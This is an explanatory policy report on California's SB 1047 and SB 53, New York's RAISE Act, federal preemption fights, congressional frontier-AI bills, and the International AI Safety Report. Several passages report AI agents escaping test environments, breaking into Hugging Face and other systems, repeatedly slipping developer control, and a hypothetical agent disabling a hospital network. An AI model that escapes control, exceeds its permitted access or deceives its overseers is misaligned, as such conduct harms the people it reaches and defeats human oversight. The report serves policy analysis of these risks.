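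That ban was the bill's main provision. In Seoul four months earlier, companies had promised to hold back models whose risks they judged intolerable. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a company over that judgment, and a judge could have ordered the company to stop. The bill also required a yearly outside audit, protected whistleblowers, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

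Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, when a small model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous than a large one doing harmless work. Others found the bill heavy-handed, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). Newsom convened a group of experts, and legislators cited its report when they passed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 also selects models by size, so his objection to that approach was probably not the main reason for the veto.

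### What the two laws require

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of covered models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule | No rule |
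| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None |
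| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Start date | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The threshold counts computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

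The second tier covers developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors, and how they manage risk from models they use only internally. After a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Their report on each new model must summarize the risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

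The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the old text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a mixture of the two texts, according to MultiState's *New York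 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul signed the original bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

This two-step procedure explains why sources give different start dates for the law. The original was to take effect 90 days after signing, so Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) gives March 19, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, changes this to January 1, 2027. The state's current code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has the later date, so that date is correct. On paper, the stricter original seems to have been in force for eight days, from March 19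 until Hochul signed the amendment.

The amended law copies much of SB 53 word for word, but New York kept a few provisions that California doesn't have. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have an office for frontier AI. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with the office naming its main owners and renew it every two years. Developers also pay the office's running costs. The office can write regulations, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. This power is the part of either law most likely to make the rules stricter over time, though a less interested governor could leave it unused.

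California's advantage is its protection for whistleblowers. Developers may not punish or silence an employee who reports a serious danger to the attorney general, and the largest must run an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors every quarter. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed it. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so leaves a gap when a model is very dangerous but nobody has broken a law.

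### One accident, two sets of deadlines

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has spent $300 million on computing to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Customers in both states use the model. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company's engineers find strong signs that an AI agent escaped from an internal test and disabled a hospital's network, and that two patients were injured. They confirm this on March 8.

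Loss of control that injures someone is a "critical safety incident" under both laws, so the deadlines are as follows.

1. If the agent is still loose and could hurt more people, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. Both states have this rule.
2. New York's 72 hours begin when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. Its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4.
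3. California's 15 days begin when the company "discovers" the incident. If that means March 1, the report is due on March 16. A company lawyer could argue that it means March 8, which would make it March 23.

If the company misses both reporting deadlines, it risks a fine of up to $1 million in each state, which together would be 0.1% of its revenue. If investigators also find that it skipped the monitoring its own framework required and told the public otherwise, that makes three violations. California could fine it $3 million, and New York could ask for $7 million if a court treats the second and third violations as "subsequent" ones at $3 million each. The total of $10 million is half a percent of the company's revenue.

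SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $30 million for the first violation alone, and the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, here $60 million. If the company had earned only $400 million the year before, it would have had the same deadlines, but neither state's law sets a fine for developers of that size that miss them.

### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required extra safeguards against things like deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to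 models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, considered the wording unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California's AI safety law turned out not to cover it (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident the law defines require a death, an injury or a full-scale catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially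 increased. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test. A prosecutor might argue that the test wasn't designed to elicit deception, but the company would have had a decent defense.

SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met that definition. Wiener has called settling for the narrower law a mistake.

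A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Some suspicion is reasonable, since a company that has just had to disclose an embarrassing accident gains if its rivals must disclose theirs. But a rule that gives the state earlier warning of accidents is still good even if it also benefits OpenAI.

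State attorneys general turned to older powers. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, whose attorney general is a Republican, jointly demanded answers from OpenAI (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law (the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly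 with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

Bonta relied on older laws even though SB 53 forbids companies from breaking their own frameworks and misleading the public about them. One likely reason is that the older laws let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while the main remedy in SB 53 is a fine of at most $1 million. His trouble with the subpoenas also shows how the narrow definition limited the state's information. If each of the 80 incidents had been reportable within 15 days, his office would have had at least a date and a description for every one.

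Four nonprofits, whose lawyers include former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems they cannot control. It lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. The nonprofits want the court to freeze the companies' models, according to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026).

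Only the attorney general can collect fines under California's SB 53, and New York's law explicitly bars private suits. Private suits may still be possible in California, where courts let plaintiffs in unfair competition cases rely on a company's violation of another statute. A plaintiff could cite a company's failure to follow its framework as the unlawful act. But a judge would have to accept that the legislature did not mean to bar private suits when it reserved the fines for the attorney general.

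### Holding companies to their own words

California's legislators found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily and that this had become an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 makes the practice compulsory, which is why some see it as consolidation.

Their best argument is that the law requires a company to follow its framework as well as publish it. Until 2026, a company that ignored its own policy faced bad press, but now it is breaking the law. In February 2026, OpenAI had to respond to the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by explaining what a sentence in its policy meant and declaring that it was complying with state law. In 2024, the same complaint would have been an argument about whether OpenAI was keeping its word, and the company could have ignored it.

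The ban on misleading statements adds to this, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a future attorney general with a good reason can examine it.

The laws also base the publication of safety frameworks on something other than goodwill, which the 2023 consensus mostly failed to do. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incidents every year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Those duties and New York's fee on developers continue whoever is governor. Judged by law, budget, staff and routine, publishing a safety framework is much more institutionalized than it was at the end of 2024.

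### What the states gave up

The opposing case begins with the bans that legislators in both states passed, and both governors rejected, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and that the final text gave up provisions on safety and liability. Neither law sets a minimum standard of care. A large developer has to follow its own framework, but it decides how strict that framework is. While accusing OpenAI, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston described the law as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

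A company can also legally lower its own standard. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the law required it only to publish the new version and its reasons, which it would surely have done anyway.

Making promises enforceable may weaken them, since a lawyer reviewing a framework that could lead to a fine will want vaguer language. There is already some evidence of this. OpenAI's defense in February depended on an ambiguity, and its later framework for regulators is separate from the one it uses to make decisions. With only a handful of companies to look at, it's too early to say whether the laws or competition caused this.

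How much of a retreat the state laws are depends on what they are compared with. SB 1047 never took effect, so it is a little odd to count its provisions as losses. It would also have been hard to apply, because a court would have had to decide what risk was "unreasonable" when experts had no agreed way of measuring it, and might have deferred to the developer's own tests. The state laws are stronger on publishing and on risks inside the company than the rules in force at the end of 2024. They are weaker in one respect than Biden's reporting duty, which covered red-team results whether or not anything had gone wrong and applied while a model was still in training.

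But the problem with incident reports doesn't depend on that comparison. Legislators wanted early warning but set the threshold so high that a several-day attack by hundreds of escaped agents did not meet it. They could fix this with a short amendment that counts, for example, any case in which a model gets out of its test environment and into someone else's systems. If California makes that change, the argument that the laws are a base to build on will look much stronger. New York's office could make part of the change by regulation. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices will also affect other governments because its law was the first.

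### Washington's attempts to override the states

All of this could disappear if the federal government overrides the state laws. Congress came close in 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz. She then proposed removing the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

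The vote is weaker evidence that state AI laws are safe from federal override than its margin suggests, though it is often cited as proof. Even Cruz voted for removal after his deal collapsed. Blackburn was worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, and the debate had little to do with frontier models. A bill that left child safety and voice copying to the states and overrode only laws like SB 53 might have won much more support.

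Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and seeking to include it in the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in protest (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States'*). Negotiators left the provision out of the final bill.

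Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws risked losing some broadband money. He also asked federal regulators to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace the states' rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

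An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law where Congress has acted, or where an agency uses powers Congress gave it, and Congress has passed nothing on frontier AI. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal attempt since that December, makes this argument (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The order's main threat to SB 53 is another clause, which singled out laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. Transparency laws are almost entirely disclosure requirements. Courts usually allow governments to require plain facts about a product, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate controversial content. A developer could argue that its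 opinion about catastrophic risk is more like those reports than like plain product facts. So the legislators who gave up the release ban to get a milder law may have ended up with a law that is easier to attack on free speech grounds.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, from June 2026, would override state AI laws for three years while setting up federal rules (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is a long time in AI, and the states would lose the power to respond just as New York's office was getting started.

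Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a bare moratorium unlikely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences among states to persist but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Both state laws partly allow for one, since the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Trump's voluntary review of new models would not qualify because it does not require anyone to report an accident.

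## Did Congress stay interested in catastrophic AI risk?

Members of Congress from both parties kept proposing federal rules for frontier AI through the 2025 retreat, and proposed many more after the accidents of summer 2026. Neither chamber passed any of them, though states were passing laws of their own. The only provisions Congress enacted on the subject are in the annual defense acts, and they apply to the Pentagon and its suppliers.

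Nine bills from these years would have put new duties on frontier developers.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Senators Romney and Moran (Republicans), Reed and Hassan (Democrats), King (independent) | A Commerce Department office reviews frontier models before release | Introduced; lapsed in January 2025 |
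| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests the most powerful models | Sent to committee |
| Incident-reporting bill, June 2026 | A House Republican | Developers report serious safety failures and security breaches | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran of Texas (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut models down, and the government can order them to | Introduced |
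| Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | Senator Warner (Democrat) | The NSA gets models at least 21 days before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Developers publish safety frameworks; state AI laws give way for three years | Introduced |
| Superintelligence ban, 2026 | Senator Sanders (independent) | Prohibits building it | No vote scheduled |
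| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | Senator Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must install a kill switch | Blocked on the Senate floor |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act, September 2026 | Senators Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | A safety board sets binding standards and sees models 45 days before release | Blocked on the Senate floor |

Six of the nine bills had a Republican sponsor, so the subject did not become a Democratic cause when Trump took office. The bill to put the US testing institute into law got further than any of these by passing a House committee, but it would place no requirements on developers.

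### Proposals and hearings in 2024 and 2025

The first and strictest proposal came in April 2024, when Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for what they called extreme AI risks, meaning help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have had to report their customers. Developers would have had to notify the government before training a frontier model and get a license before releasing it. Low-risk models could have been released with open weights, while riskier ones might have been limited to vetted customers. The framework did not cover the danger of a model escaping control.

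They turned the framework into a bill that December, about two weeks before the session ended, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

Members raised loss of control more directly at hearings. In September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley heard from former OpenAI insiders, including William Saunders, who testified that nobody knew how to keep AI as generally capable as humans safe and under control. In June 2025, five months into the retreat, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control in any country, including America, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat,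 argued that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released before people know it is safe.

The hearing showed that members could discuss the race with China and loss of control together, a few months after Vance had treated AI safety as a thing of the past. It did not commit anyone to action.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill that September. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful models, and a developer that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. That daily minimum equals the most California can charge for one violation of its law. The tests would look for loss of control as well as misuse. The department would also advise Congress on what to do if a system began to exceed human control, with nationalization among the options.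 A year later the bill had not had a vote.

### What the defense acts contain

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so that is where members usually attach measures that cannot pass alone. Three provisions in the two most recent acts relate to catastrophic AI risk.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. The provision carries no penalty.

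The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed a year later, has two more practical provisions. One directs the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI systems it buys, covering theft, tampering and insider threats, and to include them in its contracts. The other required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and to propose how the department should govern them and reduce their risks.

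The committee, created under Republican majorities, is the clearest case of Congress writing concern about future AI into law during the retreat. But its job is to advise the military on AI that the military might use or face. No provision lets anyone inspect a commercial model before its release. The security standards could still affect frontier developers, because companies would have to meet them to get Pentagon contracts. The standards also address model theft, which the White House Accord left out.

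### Kennedy's kill switch

In September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten humanity, two senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committees and debate but fails if any senator objects. The Senate had used it in January to pass a bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists that bill among the few AI measures to pass a chamber.

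John Kennedy of Louisiana went first, on September 16, with a bill requiring any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected because he wanted Congress to understand the technology first and feared that a broad mandate would reach search engines and medical software, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay.

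A threshold based on computing power, like California's, would partly address Paul's worry about scope by leaving out ordinary prescription software. But hospitals and search engines increasingly run on frontier models, so shutting one down could also disable tools that doctors use. A workable law would have to specify who gets a warning and what must keep running, and a bill that skips committee is unlikely to do that well.

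The House version, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is stricter with companies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a model, and would require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That difference matters in the cases people worry about most, because a company may not know that it needs to shut down a model. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

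Two years after Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, Senator Kennedy, a conservative Republican, asked for one on the Senate floor with little support. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

### Warner's safety board

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already introduced a bill in July. It would have made developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release and fined companies at least $100,000 for each day they kept an unregistered model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Curi (2026), *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*, reports that incident reporting would have been voluntary. The text from Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by dangerous abilities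 rather than computing power. That definition ages better than a threshold of 10^26 operations but is harder to apply in advance.

His September bill moved the main role from the NSA to the Commerce Department, where an AI Safety Board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. After a safety failure or security breach they would have 30 days to notify the government, but only 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. These details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

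To release Astra on September 3 under a 45-day requirement, OpenAI would have had to give the board access by July 20, eighteen days before the company concluded that the model might be at OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI was then still testing the model and adding safeguards, so some of the outside reviewers' findings would have been out of date by the launch.

California requires incidents covered by its law to be reported within 15 days, and New York requires the same within 72 hours. If Warner's federal bill replaced those rules, most reports would arrive later, though the bill might cover more incidents.

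Warner asked for unanimous consent on September 29, the day Trump signed the White House Accord with the AI companies. Ted Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, cited the race with China, and warned against legislating in haste.

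His first reason, a preference for relying on judges, leaves more room for agreement than the last two. California's vetoed bill also relied on judges, and it was stricter than anything the states later enacted, so a senator who wants judges could accept a strong law. The main dispute is over the demand to override the states, because Democrats would be giving up existing state laws for a federal one of uncertain strength.

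These two defeats are poor evidence of how the full Senate would vote. A single objection blocks a request for unanimous consent, however many senators support the bill, and senators often expect such requests to fail and make them to put an opponent's objection on record. The bill's backers included Andy Kim, another Democrat. In a newspaper article the same day, Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before deployment, though not for Warner's bill in particular.

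### The bargain that nobody closed

A more promising effort went on in private. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

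A power to block releases would go beyond Biden's order and every state law. The day after Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Thune said he was still working on the bill. This is some of the best evidence that interest in catastrophic risk had survived in the Republican Party. But the talks had stalled by September 29, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Senators had disagreed over how far to go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

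Obernolte and Trahan had tried a similar trade in the House. Their June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), paired outside audits with a three-year override of state laws. It also covered a wide range of other subjects, including research security and liquid cooling for computers. The override put off most Democrats. NetChoice, a technology industry group, liked the draft overall but complained on ArcaMax of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

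In July the two sponsors followed it with a bill on frontier AI alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the three-year override and would require large developers to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk. Trahan said it would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than inside the national security agencies. But in mid-September no AI safety bill had nearly enough support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson, who thought the companies could "self-police," would not act before the election, and the House left for a six-week recess.

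Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to the leaders of Congress that month that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their bill. The Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) pointed out that the parties still cooperate in crises, as they did on infrastructure and computer chips after the pandemic. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress introduced bills and wrote letters, but no bill became law. One reason may be that the AI accidents had directly harmed few voters, so even alarmed members could wait without political consequences.

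### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. They plan many bills on AI and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican majority had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it.

The Democrats' main gain is control of the agenda. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, who wants independent testing, is next in line. Johnson will no longer decide which bills the House considers, so a frontier AI bill could pass a chamber for the first time. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena companies without the president's consent, which might get more information from OpenAI than California's attorney general did. Lieu has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Democrats can also prevent a vote on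 overriding state laws, even if the administration wants one.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most new laws, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. Cruz and Paul can keep objecting to unanimous consent, and Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, is retiring. The most likely route to a statute is therefore still the bargain that failed in September, which offered strong federal duties in return for an override of state laws, although Democrats now have less reason to accept a weak version.

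Trump's opposition may not be permanent, since he went from revoking Biden's order to reviewing models himself in seventeen months. The Accord he signed acknowledges that its steps might become law.

Congress could use the annual defense act to get an AI provision past a Trump veto, as it has done before. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's act over unrelated disputes, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. That act told NIST to write its AI Risk Management Framework. An override needs many Republican votes, and Republicans would be less willing to defy him over an AI rule they disliked, so a modest provision has a better chance than a licensing scheme. The first defense act that Democratic majorities write will be the one for fiscal 2028, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027.

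Before then, the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is due to give the new Congress a report that an earlier Congress required, by January 31, 2027.

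## Did the shared scientific assessment of AI risk continue?

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley, where governments that were not ready to agree on rules agreed to ask scientists what was known. It continued after the 2025 retreat and kept the word "safety" in its title, but the US government did not support the 2026 edition. The United Nations has since created a second body that does similar work on behalf of many more countries. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, also co-chairs the UN body.

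### How the report is made

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the assessment. Britain's testing institute runs the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) promised to keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the project. Of the fourteen secretariat staff for the 2026 edition, nine worked at the British institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The project therefore still depends mostly on British staff and money.

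More than 30 writers, mostly academics and researchers at nonprofits, draft the text. Specialists comment on early versions. A full draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and an Expert Advisory Panel. Each supporting government nominates one panel member, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD.

The nominees can comment on the draft, but the writers decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. In 2024, nominees who still disagreed could have their objections printed, and only Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe did. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

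The UK government modeled the report's principles partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a determined government can weaken a sentence. Governments have no such power over Bengio's text, but they haven't agreed to it, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments supporting it.

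The UK government's published rules also require the reports to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. This makes it easier for China, Saudi Arabia and the EU, which regulate AI very differently, to nominate people to the same project. The reports instead describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

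### Who backed each edition

| Edition | Experts involved | Countries with a nominee | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Saif Khan, Commerce Department |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | Saif Khan, Commerce Department |
| Second report, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 | None |

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was written without input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. Bengio opened later editions to them, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full reports. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026.

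The first full report appeared on January 29, 2025, nine days after Trump took office. Khan had been on the panel since the Biden administration, so his name is weak evidence of what the new government thought. The report was already out of date, because the writers had stopped work on December 5, before OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. In a note added to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) said o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He warned readers that AI had gained abilities since the text was written.

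Later that year, the team began publishing shorter "key updates" because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The November update covered safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) concluded that safeguards were improving but that it was often unclear how well they prevented harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists nominees from every country on the 2025 panel except the United States. Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to back the report. The project lost little expertise, since researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley still wrote parts of the report and the big American developers still reviewed it. The loss was political, because nominees are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and nobody now has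 that job in Washington.

The 2026 edition is also narrower. The 2025 report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the new one concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said the scope narrowed because evidence is thinnest at the frontier and the UN's new panel would cover the wider effects. The official summits were meanwhile moving from severe risks to a general agenda, so the report ended up closer to the 2023 consensus than they did.

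### How the evidence changed

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, found no clear current threat from general-purpose models in biology. Few studies had tested whether a model helps someone obtain a pathogen more than the internet does. Their results were mixed, and none had tested help with practical laboratory work. The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because too little research existed.

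The February 2026 assessment included much more evidence on whether AI could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, a skill that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. In another study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

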